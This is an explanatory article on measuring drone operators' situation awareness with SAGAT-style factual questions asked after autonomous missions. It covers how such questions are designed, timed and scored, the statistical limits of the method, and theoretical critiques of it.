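# Measuring Operators' Situation Awareness with SAGAT-Style Questions after Autonomous Drone Missions

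## Background: supervising autonomous drones and testing what the operator knows

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) measures how much the operator of a complex system knows about what that system is doing. A researcher asks the operator factual questions, such as where each aircraft is or which one has the least battery left, and checks the answers against a record of the true state. In the standard method, the researcher asks these questions during an unannounced pause in a simulation. Researchers who study people supervising autonomous drones sometimes ask the same kind of question only after the mission. This is easier to arrange, but the operator then has to recall a situation that has passed, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

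### Supervising several drones

The operator of a self-flying drone gives it a destination or an area to inspect instead of steering it continuously, and the onboard computer works out how to get there. Human factors researchers call this supervisory control. Chancey and Politowicz (2024), in *NASA Study*, a presentation on interruptions during multi-vehicle supervision, use the engineer Thomas Sheridan's definition, in which a human intermittently sets subgoals for a computer and receives information from it, while the computer runs the inner control loop through actuators and sensors.

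Because the computer does the continuous work, one person can in principle supervise several drones. The supervisor typically has a map showing every aircraft and its route, beside a panel of readings such as altitude, battery charge and radio link. The supervisor mostly watches these displays for exceptions, such as a drone that has left its route or stopped without an obvious reason, and then decides whether to leave the automation alone, send the drone somewhere else or take manual control. Chancey and Politowicz compare this role to the "pilot monitoring" in an airliner, the crew member who follows the flight path while a colleague flies, and who speaks up or steps in when the aircraft deviates. They also describe an awkward split in drone operations, where the automation may have the authority to choose a new course of action while the human remains responsible for the flight.

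In *FleetScape* (2026), an evaluation of a mixed-reality tabletop display, drone pilots supervised fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones inspecting buildings. They launched drones once they had charged, rerouted them to improve coverage of the building surfaces, and flew one by hand when necessary.

Nobody has a general figure for how many vehicles one person can handle. The earlier studies that Chancey and Politowicz collected give numbers from two aerial vehicles to twelve missiles, and the delivery company Zipline is a case of one operator for 24 aircraft. These numbers come from different vehicles, tasks and degrees of automation, so a designer cannot treat them as a range to choose from.

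Companies have a commercial reason to want each supervisor to handle more aircraft. Wisk (2026), a Boeing subsidiary developing an air taxi with no pilot on board, announced in July that it had tested one ground supervisor overseeing three autonomous aircraft in a joint simulation with NASA. The test connected Wisk's laboratory in Mountain View, California, to an air traffic control simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The simulated aircraft flew fixed instrument routes between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport, about 65 kilometers apart, among conventional traffic. Air traffic controllers talked to the supervisors using existing tools and procedures.

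Paul Brinkmann reported in the magazine *Aerospace America* that the simulations took four days. Some scenarios included a missed approach followed by a landing at an alternate site, and in some a single supervisor had more than one emergency at once. Wisk's program manager, Annie Cheng, told Brinkmann that dropping the requirement of one pilot per aircraft lowers operating costs. NASA's reasons for studying remote supervision also include rising cargo demand and a limited supply of pilots (Ryan, 2026, *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*). One person may not be able to supervise many more than three aircraft. Brinkmann notes that NASA researchers had reported in January that monitoring more than four could overwhelm one person.

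Wisk presented the exercise as evidence that a 1:3 ratio of supervisors to aircraft is feasible. Its announcement says the teams measured situation awareness, but it gives no scores and names only two instruments, both of them workload scales. Readers therefore can't tell how much the supervisors knew about each of their three aircraft while the flights were going well, or how quickly that knowledge declined when two aircraft had emergencies at the same time.

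The US Air Force has a related problem with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters and be supervised by pilots who are also flying their own aircraft. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* that officials and manufacturers have proposed ratios ranging from three to eight drones per fighter. On December 1, 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, told a conference that the service risked "drowning people in the data" once it had connected all the systems. Showing operators more data does not guarantee that they know more, so researchers need a way to test what operators know.

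### The three levels of situation awareness

That knowledge is usually called situation awareness. The most widely used definition has three levels and comes from the human factors engineer Mica Endsley, who restated it in her chapter on measurement in *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems*, the 1994 proceedings edited by Gilson, Garland and Koonce.

Suppose that one person is supervising three delivery drones on a windy afternoon.

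- Level 1 is perception of what is happening. The supervisor knows that the second drone is at 80 meters, heading north, with 30% of its battery left.
- Level 2 is understanding of what it means. The supervisor realizes that 30% is too little for the drone to finish its delivery and fly home against the wind.
- Level 3 is projection of what comes next. The supervisor expects the drone to divert to a landing site within about four minutes, and sees that its new path will cross the third drone's route.

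The levels build on one another, but people do not always reach them in order. An experienced supervisor may expect a diversion because drones on that route usually divert in a north wind, without having read the battery figure. That supervisor would answer a Level 3 question about the diversion correctly but miss a Level 1 question about the battery.

Researchers measure awareness separately from performance because one can be good when the other is poor. In *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023), Green, Armstrong and Mantua of the Institute for Defense Analyses describe the connection as probabilistic, meaning that good awareness makes good decisions more likely but does not guarantee them. The gap between awareness and performance can be especially wide with autonomous drones, since all three may deliver their parcels and land safely while the supervisor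 is not paying attention, and the inattention would not appear in the mission record.

A bad outcome is also ambiguous because, as Endsley points out in her chapter in Gilson and colleagues, it comes at the end of a long string of mental steps. The operator may have lacked a piece of information, or may have had it and decided badly under a heavy workload, and those problems need different remedies. Endsley was also doubtful about eye tracking and brain recordings. An eye tracker can show that someone looked at a battery gauge, but not that they took in the number or understood its importance.

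Direct questions can detect such differences. Green and colleagues describe an experiment by Endsley in which operators had lower Level 2 awareness when they monitored a fully automated system than when they worked with partial automation or none. This result is worrying for designers of drone control rooms, because fuller automation is supposed to let one person supervise more aircraft.

### SAGAT in its standard form

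Endsley presented the technique at an aerospace electronics conference in a paper titled *Situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT)* (Endsley, 1988). Designers of fighter cockpits had competing ideas for displays that would help a pilot survive combat, and Endsley offered SAGAT as an objective way to measure a pilot's awareness with any given design.

Endsley described the procedure in more detail in a chapter of Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995). The operator carries out a simulated mission as usual. At a randomly chosen moment, the simulation stops without warning and the displays go blank. This pause is called a freeze, and one trial may contain several. During the freeze, the operator answers a quick series of questions about the situation at that moment, guessing if unsure. After a fixed time, the displays return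 and the mission resumes from where it stopped, even if the operator hasn't finished the questions.

The simulator's computer stores the true values of what the questions cover, but it may hold no answer to questions about meaning or the near future. In that case, an experienced observer with access to all the information supplies one. These records and judgments form the ground truth. A numerical answer counts as correct if it falls within a set tolerance of the true value, such as 10 miles per hour for groundspeed in Endsley's example. The researcher then calculates how often operators were right about each item and can compare the results across displays or levels of automation.

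Blanking the displays during a freeze prevents the operator from reading the answers off them. The timing has to be random because participants in earlier studies noticed when freezes coincided with particular events or always came at the same point, and could prepare for them. Endsley advised against any freeze in the first three to five minutes, since an operator needs time to build a picture of the situation. The questions cover everything the operator needs to know, including matters that seem unimportant at the time. If a researcher asked only about battery levels, participants would soon watch the batteries and neglect everything else. A new battery display would then appear to improve awareness even if it had only shifted attention to the batteries.

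Endsley also wanted the answers "while fresh in the operators' minds", because collecting data on mental events afterwards had caused many problems. The freeze let her get them early without talking to operators while they worked.

Drone researchers still use SAGAT in this form. In *FleetScape*, during freezes, the pilots answered questions about the mission's progress and the drones' status. One Level 2 question was why the automation on particular drones had stopped, which is close to what a real supervisor would have to work out before intervening.

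Two other measures often appear alongside SAGAT. The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) asks operators questions while the task continues and the displays stay visible, and records how long they take to answer correctly. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is a questionnaire in which operators rate their own awareness. Researchers at Cranfield University used it in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026).

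### Asking when the task is over

Some researchers keep SAGAT's factual questions and its scoring against ground truth but drop the freeze, so the operator answers only after finishing the task. This departs from Endsley's design, even where a paper calls it SAGAT, and gives up an important part of the design's purpose. During a freeze, the operator answers in the middle of a scenario that is about to resume, whereas post-task answers depend on memory of a scenario that has finished. How much this matters depends on the delay and on what the operator has to recall.

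Besides affecting memory, moving the questions to the end of a trial makes their timing predictable, so after one or two trials participants know exactly when the questions will come. It also yields only one sample of an operator's awareness per trial. Endsley found no ill effects from as many as three freezes in a 15-minute trial, which would yield three samples. The advantage of asking after the last action is that the questions cannot interrupt the work.

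The main reason for accepting the loss is that a real flight cannot be paused. A multirotor drone can hover while its supervisor fills in a form, but hovering drains its battery, and a fixed-wing drone cannot hover. Green and colleagues consider interruptions for questions disruptive and possibly dangerous in military trials of new equipment, which aim to be as realistic as possible. In her chapter for Garland and Endsley, Endsley considered questioning one pilot in flight while another took the controls, but only with extreme caution and not in every field. *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (Festa, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a study of brain recordings that Endsley co-wrote, gives the need for simulation freezes as a limit on SAGAT's use in real-world settings.

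Another reason to ask the questions after the mission is that many drone experiments give each participant a series of brief missions. If a mission lasts five minutes and the first three to five must be free of freezes, a freeze could occur only in the last two minutes, at most. It would hardly surprise the participant, and it would interrupt a large part of the task.

A questionnaire at the end of a mission is also simpler to set up, because it needs no software to halt the simulation, hide the displays and restart it. Green and colleagues say that end-of-mission surveys are easy to run and preserve realism, but they warn that memory can distort the answers. They are writing about self-ratings, however, and factual questions take more work. Someone must determine what the operator needed to know and have an accurate record of what the vehicles were doing. Without these, a team can still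 hand out a rating scale but cannot score a factual test. Green and colleagues suggest that military testers leave the main exercise uninterrupted and add a short separate one, in a simulator or in the field, with pauses for questions.

### Final-state and retrospective questions

Post-task questions can be final-state or retrospective. A final-state question is about the situation at the instant the task stopped, such as "Where was each drone when the screen went blank?" A retrospective question is about an earlier moment, such as "How much battery did the third drone have when the second one lost its radio link?"

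Chancey and Politowicz planned a NASA experiment that included final-state questions. Participants with drone or piloting experience watched ten-minute recordings of two or four air taxis and had to stay ready to take over, while a memory task interrupted them at intervals. Each recording had three 75-second sets of questions. The first two were ordinary freezes, one at a random point between the third and sixth minutes and the other between the sixth and ninth. The third set came at the end of the scenario. Averaging all three would mix two kinds of measurement, although the difference between them is small here.

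A freeze places little demand on memory because the operator answers at once about what was on the screen a moment ago. A final-state question makes almost the same demand if the displays disappear as the task ends and the questions follow immediately. However, operators can predict the end of a mission more easily than a freeze, and the end may not be representative of the mission. If every drone has already landed, the operator has nothing left to project, so a Level 3 question is pointless. Researchers can avoid this by ending the trial while the drones are still in the air.

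Retrospective questions are much further from the original method. The operator has to remember an earlier state of the mission and separate it from what happened afterwards. The researcher needs a time-stamped log to establish what was true at that moment, and has to describe the moment clearly enough for the operator to recall it. Level 3 questions are affected most, because an operator who has watched a drone run short of power and land in a field can no longer say what they had expected it to do without being influenced by the outcome.

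## How the questions are written, asked and scored

A researcher first has to decide what the operator ought to know, whether the questions are about the final state or an earlier moment. Someone supervising eight drones can call up hundreds of readings but needs only some of them. If the questions are drawn from whatever the software logs, operators will earn points for remembering numbers that don't affect any decision.

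### From the operator's goals to the questions

Analysts usually choose what to ask through goal-directed task analysis. According to *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, the analyst interviews people who know the system and the job, then arranges their answers in a hierarchy that runs from the operator's goals, to the decisions those goals require, to the information needed for each decision. The analyst also sorts the information into the three levels of situation awareness.

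In an invented mission, one operator supervises eight drones photographing a road bridge with twelve piers. Each drone photographs its assigned piers and flies back to one of four charging pads on the riverbank when its battery falls to 25%. The steel deck sometimes blocks the GPS signal, and a drone that loses GPS hovers until the operator moves it.

One of the operator's goals is to get every drone home, which means repeatedly deciding whether to call a drone back early. To decide, the operator needs to know the drone's charge and its distance from the pads (Level 1), whether the charge is enough to finish the current pier (Level 2), and whether a pad will be free when the drone arrives (Level 3). Each of these requirements can become a question. This goal doesn't require knowing the drone's camera settings, so a question about them would have to be based on another goal.

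*A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) includes a full analysis of this kind. Operators in the study used a tablet to help 20 simulated robots find a target while keeping them out of hazardous areas. The requirements for avoiding hazards include the positions of the hazardous areas and of the robots already lost (Level 1), where most of the losses have occurred (Level 2), and how many more robots the hazards could disable in the next few seconds (Level 3). The researchers also grouped the requirements by subject, such as location, time remaining and trapped robots, which makes it easy to see when a set of questions omits a subject.

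Interviews with experts are a problem when nobody has done the job yet. Da Silva, Scott and Cummings (2007), in *Design Methodology for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Team Coordination*, had this problem because they were designing for one operator with several drones, while each drone of the time needed several operators. They built on Hybrid Cognitive Task Analysis, which starts from a written scenario instead of from experts. The analyst divides the scenario into tasks, charts the order of events, and draws "decision ladders" that show the steps an operator would probably reason through. The quality of the resulting requirements depends on how accurately the analyst guesses that reasoning. Some companies now employ people who supervise many aircraft, but a parcel company's supervisors may know little about inspecting bridges, so a team may need to combine interviews with a scenario.

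### Eight questions for the bridge inspection

A set of final-state questions for the bridge mission might look like this.

| | Level | Question | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Mark the position of every drone on the map. | Logged positions |
| 2 | 1 | Which drones have lost GPS? Tick all that apply. | Logged GPS status |
| 3 | 1 | How much charge does drone 6 have? | Logged charge, within 5 percentage points |
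| 4 | 2 | Which drones have too little charge to finish the pier they are on? | Calculation from charge, work left and distance home |
| 5 | 2 | Which unfinished piers have no drone assigned to them? | Mission plan and logged progress |
| 6 | 2 | Which drone most needs your attention? | Judgment of two experts |
| 7 | 3 | If nobody intervenes, which drone will go back to charge next? | Simulation run onward from the stop |
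| 8 | 3 | If nobody intervenes, will any drone have to wait for a pad in the next two minutes? | Simulation run onward from the stop |

The last two questions need the phrase "if nobody intervenes". Without it, a good supervisor who foresees a queue at the charging pads could reasonably answer that there will be no queue, because they would prevent it.

A question can also reveal the answer to another. "Why has drone 5 stopped?" would be a good Level 2 question, but it reveals that drone 5 has stopped, which helps the operator answer question 2. Wattearachchi and colleagues' survey had no back button, so participants could not use a later question to correct an earlier answer, but this does not help if the revealing question comes first.

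Dependence between questions can also lower an operator's score. In *FleetScape*, pilots said how many drones had stopped working automatically and then gave the cause for each of those drones. A pilot who had overlooked one stopped drone would probably lose credit on both questions for one lapse. The first question also has a weakness, because an operator can give the right number while being wrong about which drones have stopped. If drones 2 and 5 have stopped, an operator who believes that drones 3 and 7 have stopped will correctly answer "two". Asking which drones have stopped takes a few seconds longer but exposes the mistake.

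Trends are sometimes more useful than exact values. Collier and Follesø, in a chapter in Garland and Endsley, adapted SAGAT for nuclear control rooms as the Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory (SACRI). Operators said whether a quantity, such as the level in a pressure vessel, had risen, fallen or stayed the same compared with the recent past, how it compared with its normal state, and how it would change over the next few minutes. The inventory had 105 questions, three for each of 35 quantities. A bridge inspector could similarly be asked whether the wind is strengthening, which may matter more than its exact speed.

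Questions need a trial run before the experiment, because experts and participants can interpret the same words differently. For *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness (QASA)*, Edgar, Catherwood and colleagues (2018) had a senior fire officer write 42 true-or-false statements about a simulated factory fire. Two firefighters rated the importance of each statement, and 35 others went through the scenario and judged whether the statements were true. Only about 10% answered correctly for "There was only a small amount of storage". Guessing should give about 50%, so a result that low suggested that the participants and the officer had different ideas of a small amount. The researchers dropped that statement, four whose importance the raters disagreed about and six they thought unimportant, which left 31.

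The same check would catch a question such as "Is drone 4 close to the pier?" if its author took "close" to mean within five meters and the participants took it to mean within two. It also identifies questions that nearly everyone gets right, which cannot show that one display is better than another.

### Recording the true answers

For a final-state question, the simulator has to save the state of every drone when the screens go dark. The time-stamped log for retrospective questions should also include what the displays showed, because if a warning reached the screen four seconds late, the operator could not have seen it during those four seconds.

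The displayed state can differ from the true state. *FleetScape*'s simulator gave each drone a true position and sent the pilot's headset a second position, with an error of up to three meters, to imitate imperfect GPS. A pilot who reported the displayed position exactly could be three meters off. Charles Billings, in his commentary in Garland and Endsley, uses the psychologist Richard Pew's distinction between ideal awareness, which matches the real situation, and attainable awareness, which is the best anyone could have with the information available. Scoring against the true state tests the operator and the display together, which is reasonable for comparing displays. Scoring against the displayed state is fairer when the purpose is to compare operators. If the log records both states, a researcher can find out whether a wrong answer began with the operator or the equipment.

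The logs don't record which drone "needs your attention most", so experts have to decide the correct answer to question 6. Endsley recommended an experienced observer for such answers, but Lau, Jamieson and Skraaning (2014) point out in *Inter-rater reliability of query/probe-based techniques for measuring situation awareness* that expert judgment adds human variability to the measurement. Researchers therefore have to check how well the experts agree. For the bridge mission, two experts could study the saved state separately, without seeing the participants' answers, and each choose a drone. If they often choose different drones, the question has no dependable answer and should be removed.

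Predictions are easier to score after a mission than during a freeze. Once the operator has finished, the researcher can let the simulation run for two more minutes with nobody at the controls and see which drone returns first. After an ordinary freeze, the operator takes over again and may change the outcome, so the researcher would have to run a separate copy of the simulation. *FleetScape* instead scored a projection answer 1 if it was coherent with the reason the pilot gave and 0 if it was not. This gives credit for sensible reasoning about an uncertain future, but a pilot who reasons well from a false belief about the drones can also score 1.

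### Choosing when to stop the mission

At the natural end of the bridge mission, the drones have landed and every pier is finished, so the correct answer is "none" to questions 2, 4 and 5 and "no" to question 8. An operator who had paid no attention for ten minutes could answer all four correctly.

Stopping the mission partway through without warning avoids this. The trial does not resume, so the questions are still post-task questions, but the drones are in the air with problems unresolved. For a mission that would take about fifteen minutes, the researcher could choose a random stopping time between the fifth and twelfth minutes and tell participants only that missions vary in length. The practice missions have to vary too. If they all end at eight minutes, participants will expect the first real mission to do the same.

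Random timing gives a fair sample of the mission, including the quiet parts, which Endsley suggested separating from busy moments in the analysis. It works better with many freezes than with one per mission, since chance might put most of the GPS failures under one display and most of the quiet flying under the other. *FleetScape* used preset pauses instead: one in normal flight, one during a GPS error and one during a GPS error while drones were returning to land. A researcher with one freeze per mission can prepare a similar mix of moments and use each equally often with each display.

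With preset stops, as with badly timed freezes, participants may learn to start memorizing as soon as a GPS warning appears. Some missions should therefore include a GPS failure that the operator deals with several minutes before the stop, and others should stop when nothing has gone wrong.

Stopping a mission early also cuts off its performance data. If an inspection stops at the eighth minute, its completion time is unknown, but the number of photographs taken per minute is still usable. Endsley's cautious option for SAGAT was to run half the trials without breaks, and doing the same here would provide complete missions.

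### Asking the questions

Participants need to practice before the measured missions begin. Endsley found that three to five rounds of questions were usually enough for people to become comfortable with the procedure and clear up doubts about how to answer. With only one round per mission, that could take five practice missions, so it is quicker to freeze a practice mission several times and ask a round of questions at each freeze. *FleetScape*'s pilots practiced this way, in a session with five drones and three pauses. The researcher also tells participants to do the job as they normally would and to treat the questions as secondary.

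At the stop, operators must no longer be able to see or hear anything that could supply an answer. Collier and Follesø turned their operators away from the control panels. In drone studies the sound must also be turned off, because many systems announce warnings and landings aloud, and an alert during the questions could reveal an answer. If several people took part in the mission, they answer at the same time without talking to each other.

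For locations, the operator marks positions on a map instead of describing them in words. The map shows fixed features, such as the piers, the riverbank and the charging pads, but no drones. Wattearachchi and colleagues had participants mark squares on a grid with the same gesture they used in the task, so an unfamiliar way of answering was less likely to lower their scores. Researchers have to decide beforehand whether the marks need drone numbers. If an operator marks all the right places but swaps drones 3 and 4, they know where the fleet is but have confused the two drones. A single score for labeled positions would count both as lost. Scoring the places first and the labels second separates the two kinds of error.

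The other questions should come in a different random order for each participant. Memory fades and earlier answers interfere with later ones, so a question that always came last would seem harder than it is. When there are too many questions for one stop, Endsley advised choosing some at random each time. SACRI's computer drew 12 of its 105 questions, spread evenly across plant processes and time frames. But in *Sampling error and other statistical problems with query-based situation awareness measures*, Landry and Yoo (2012) used repeated random simulations to show that sampling from a larger pool makes statistical tests less able to detect real differences. One stop per mission already yields few answers, so it is usually better to ask everyone the same short set of questions than to ask each person part of a long list.

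A time limit is useful even after the mission has ended, because without one some participants will work out where the drones must have been, and their scores will partly reflect patience. Endsley reported that two-minute stops caused no difficulty, and counted any question the participant had seen but not answered as wrong. Eight questions in two minutes allow 15 seconds each, which is tight for placing eight drones on a map, so three minutes may be more realistic.

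### Tolerance bands and guessing

Question 3 accepts answers within five percentage points of the true charge, because hardly any operators will remember that drone 6 had exactly 43%. The tolerance should depend on how wrong an operator could be and still make the same decision. At 60% charge, an error of ten points may not change the decision. Near the 25% limit, an operator who thinks a drone has 27% when it has 23% is scored as correct, despite being wrong about whether it should already be heading home. When a decision depends on a limit like this, it is better to ask whether the drone is above or below it.

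Edgar and colleagues apply the same reasoning to true-or-false statements. If a pilot should know their height to within 50 meters, a false statement can be wrong by 51 meters. A statement wrong by 500 meters would be so easy to reject that it would reveal little about the pilot's awareness.

Widening a band also makes lucky guesses more common. If the drones' charges could be anywhere from 25% to 100%, a random answer has about a 13% chance of landing within five points of the truth and a 27% chance of landing within ten. The chance is 50% for a yes-or-no question and 25% for one with four options. If some operators know the answer and the rest guess blindly, then

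share correct = share who know + (share who don't know × chance of a lucky guess).

If 70% of operators answer a yes-or-no question correctly, this formula implies that only 40% knew the answer. The same score implies 60% for a four-option question and about 65% for the battery question with its five-point band. A researcher comparing the three scores without this adjustment would conclude that operators were equally well informed about all three.

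The formula is crude because people seldom guess blindly. An operator who has no idea which drones have lost GPS still knows that most drones usually have it. Endsley wanted participants to guess because operators also use such default assumptions from experience when they make real decisions. Wattearachchi and colleagues instead told participants to choose "I don't know" if they were unsure. This option separates ignorance from false belief, which is useful when a false belief could send someone to the wrong drone. However, cautious people score lower than bold people with the same knowledge, and a display that makes operators more confident without improving their knowledge could raise their scores. Edgar and colleagues ask for an answer every time and then for a confidence rating on a four-point scale from "guess" to "certain", which keeps most of the advantages of both methods and adds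 a few seconds per question.

A researcher could estimate how many questions can be answered correctly from default assumptions alone by giving them to a few people who have flown the practice missions but have not seen the mission being tested. If these people get 60% right, an operator who gets 65% has done little better than someone relying on default assumptions.

### Scoring an answer that names several drones

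Scoring question 2 takes more thought because the answer is a list. Suppose drones 2 and 5 have lost GPS, and the operator ticks drones 2, 3 and 7.

Suppose a question asks which of eight drones have failed. The correct answer is drones 2 and 5, but the operator ticks 2, 3 and 7. The strictest rule gives credit only for a perfect list, so the operator scores 0, the same as someone who noticed neither failure. A more lenient rule scores each drone separately. The operator was right to tick drone 2 and to leave drones 1, 4, 6 and 8 unticked, which makes 5 out of 8. However, an operator who ticks no drones would score 6 out of 8 under this rule despite missing both failures, because the other six drones were correctly left unticked.

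*FleetScape* scored lists with the Jaccard index, which is the number of drones on both the operator's list and the true list divided by the number on at least one of them. Here only drone 2 is on both lists, and drones 2, 3, 5 and 7 are on at least one, so the score is 1/4. An empty list now earns 0, as it should, but ticking all eight drones also earns 1/4, because two of the eight have lost GPS. The index is undefined when no drone has lost GPS and the operator correctly ticks none, so the researcher has to add a rule that this counts as 1.

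| Operator's answer | Perfect list only | Drone by drone | Overlap | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticks 2, 3 and 7 | 0 | 5/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/6 |
| Ticks no drone | 0 | 6/8 | 0 | 0/2 | 0/6 |
| Ticks all eight | 0 | 2/8 | 1/4 | 2/2 | 6/6 |
| Ticks 2 and 5 | 1 | 8/8 | 1 | 2/2 | 0/6 |

The last two columns distinguish between answers that look alike in the single scores. The hit rate is the share of drones with a real problem that the operator ticked, and the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy drones that the operator ticked. The operator who ticked drones 2, 3 and 7 caught half of the drones with a real problem and ticked a third of the healthy ones.

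In the bridge inspection, a false alarm makes the operator check a healthy drone, while a miss leaves a drone hovering under the deck until its battery runs down. A new display with more warnings might increase hits as well as false alarms, so anyone deciding whether to buy it would want to know about both. Saner (2009) also warned, in an analysis of shared awareness within a military command structure, that failing to account for errors in awareness may lead to overestimating performance.

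Signal detection theory, which deals with how well people tell real signals from noise, offers a way to combine the two rates without rewarding people who tick everything or nothing. Both SACRI and Edgar and colleagues' method use a measure called A′ ("A prime"). When the hit rate H is higher than the false-alarm rate F, the formula is

A′ = 0.5 + [(H − F)² + (H − F)] / [4H(1 − F)].

An A′ of 0.5 means the operator cannot tell failed drones from healthy ones, and 1 means the operator distinguishes them perfectly. For the operator who ticked 2, 3 and 7, A′ is about 0.65. Ticking no drones or all of them makes H and F equal, which is scored as 0.5. A companion measure, B″, shows whether the operator tends to tick boxes or leave them empty.

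One operator's answer about eight drones is far too little data for a reliable A′. If two of the drones have failed, a single extra tick could move the hit rate from a half to one. Edgar and colleagues treat 20 statements per scenario as the absolute minimum, because with fewer, a few responses have too much influence. Pooling answers across operators helps. If 24 operators each answer question 2 with two failed drones and six healthy ones, there are 48 chances for a hit and 144 for a false alarm. Even then, the report should give H and F beside A′ so readers can see which kind of error changed.

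### How many answers a comparison needs

Endsley wrote that 30 to 60 answers to each question for each design had been adequate in experiments where every participant used every design. Sixty is the safer target, but it is hard to reach with post-task questions because each participant answers each question only once per mission.

Suppose that 24 operators each fly one bridge mission with each of two displays. Asking after the mission gives 24 answers per question per display, which is below even the lower figure. Three freezes in each mission would give 72. If 70% of the answers are correct, the approximate 95% margin of error is

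1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / n),

where n is the number of answers. This comes to 18 percentage points for 24 answers, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 88%. With 72 answers the margin is 11 points, and with 60 it is 12.

A comparison between displays is even less certain, because each display's score has its own error. If the two sets of answers were unrelated, the margin of error on the difference would be about 26 points with 24 answers per display and 15 points with 72. Having the same people use both displays usually narrows this margin, because operators who answer well with one display tend to answer well with the other. Even so, a study with one set of post-task questions and 24 participants could easily miss a ten-point improvement, so a finding of "no significant difference" from such a study is weak evidence that the displays are equally good.

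The figure for 72 answers is too optimistic, however, because the formula assumes that all the answers are independent, and three answers from the same person are not. Somebody who never looks at the battery panel will probably get the battery question wrong at all three freezes, so the second and third wrong answers add little information. If the correlation between answers from the same person is 0.3, the 72 answers are equivalent to about 45 independent ones, and the margin is 13 points. If each person got the same result at all three freezes, the 72 answers would be equivalent to only 24 independent ones.

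A researcher who asks questions only after each mission can also collect 72 answers by having each operator fly three short missions per display, but answers from the same operator are still not independent. Recruiting more operators is statistically better because it adds independent answers, but trained drone pilots are harder to find than extra simulator time.

Right-or-wrong answers don't meet the assumptions of an analysis of variance, so Endsley suggested applying an arcsine transformation first or using tests such as chi-square and Cochran's Q. A plain chi-square test treats every answer as independent, so it does not suit repeated answers from the same operators. Cochran's Q compares matched answers from the same people, so it suits a design with one answer per person per display. When each person gives several answers per display, a logistic model that includes the operator as a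 source of variation is now more common.

### One score per question or one total

Adding all the scores from post-task questions into a single total can hide what the experiment was meant to find. It also makes the margin of error look much smaller than it is, because it counts 192 answers (eight from each operator) when only 24 people took part.

A new display might make battery levels more prominent and the map smaller. Correct answers about charge might then rise from 50% to 80%, while correct answers about position fall from 80% to 50%. The average would be 65% with either display. A designer who saw only the average would conclude that the new display had no effect, when it had shifted the operators' attention from position to charge.

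Totals are least trustworthy when participants answer different questions. Landry and Yoo also found in their simulations that results can be misleading when every question is assumed to be equally likely to get a correct answer. If 90% of operators get the easy half of the questions right and only 50% get the hard half right, an operator who draws four easy questions will look far more aware than an equally good operator who draws four hard ones.

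Adding the answers into one score is also questionable, because the questions may not measure a single thing. Edgar and colleagues checked whether their 35 firefighters' scores on the 42 statements rose and fell together. The measure of consistency was −0.01, whereas a test of one underlying ability should come much closer to 1. Firefighters who were right about one feature of the fire were no more likely to be right about the others. The researchers leave open whether such questions should correlate. Knowing a drone's battery level may be separate from knowing where it is.

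If the researcher scores eight independent questions separately at the usual 5% significance threshold, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one will show a significant difference between two identical displays. The researcher should therefore name the one or two questions that matter most before collecting any data, and treat unexpected differences on the others as ideas for another experiment. For the new battery display, questions 3 and 4 would be the natural choice, with question 1 to check whether the operators had lost track of where the drones were.

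## Theoretical arguments about what a correct answer shows

Suppose an operator on the bridge inspection says, correctly, that drone 6 has about 43% of its charge left. Unless this was a lucky guess, the operator could state the charge when the question came. Researchers usually want to conclude something broader, which is that operators with more correct answers had better situation awareness while they were working. That conclusion depends on four assumptions:

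- Operators need the knowledge in question to do the job.
- Aware operators hold that knowledge in mind and do not have to look it up.
- Operators can report what they know.
- The questions cover everything important that the job requires operators to know.

Researchers who treat a wrong answer as a lapse assume that the operator needed the fact, should have had it in mind and could have reported it. If they also treat a perfect score as proof of good awareness, they assume that the questions covered everything important.

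### Whether the questions match the job

What an operator needs to know, and so how serious a wrong answer is, depends on what the automation does. Because the bridge drones return to charge by themselves, an operator whose only job is to help stuck drones hardly needs to know the exact charge of a healthy one. The charge matters a great deal if the operator also assigns drones to new piers, because a drone with 43% may have enough power for a nearby pier but not for a distant one. This complicates any comparison between levels of automation, since scores may fall with fuller automation partly because operators have less use for the facts, although they would need them again if the automation failed.

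The questions may also miss important kinds of awareness. Richard Pew, in his chapter in Garland and Endsley, lists five kinds: awareness of space, of the mission and its goals, of the system, of available resources, and of what the rest of the crew knows and thinks is happening. None of the eight bridge questions is about other people, so an operator could answer them all correctly without knowing that a technician was standing directly beneath drone 5. Psychologists call a test's coverage of its subject content validity. In *Measures of Situation Awareness*, a review for the US Air Force, Fracker (1991) considered it a serious difficulty for measures of awareness.

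### Knowing a fact or knowing where to find it

Some researchers reject the assumption that aware operators hold the facts in memory. Chiappe, Strybel and Vu (2015), in *A Situated Approach to the Understanding of Dynamic Situations*, argue that operators follow a situation by combining what they remember with what their displays show. They say an operator can be aware of information either by storing it in memory or by remembering where it is on the display and being able to get it quickly. In Endsley's three-level model, only stored information counts as awareness.

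According to *A Situated Approach to Situation Awareness (SA)*, an explanation from CHAAT, a research center at California State University, Long Beach, operators store a general outline of which objects are around them and where. They do not build a detailed and stable internal picture, because storing and processing information internally takes a lot of mental effort.

A bridge supervisor who works this way might know that battery levels are in the right-hand column and that drone 6 is in the sixth row. They could give drone 6's charge in a second with the screen on, but might have no idea what it was with the screen dark. In that case, a post-task question or a freeze would give them the same score as someone who had never noticed the battery column. Chiappe and colleagues therefore concentrate on SPAM, which leaves the displays visible.

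If they are right, a good display could even lower recall scores. Operators have little reason to memorize a number they can find at a glance, but they may well memorize one that takes six seconds to find. A researcher who used post-task questions to compare a display of each kind might choose the worse one.

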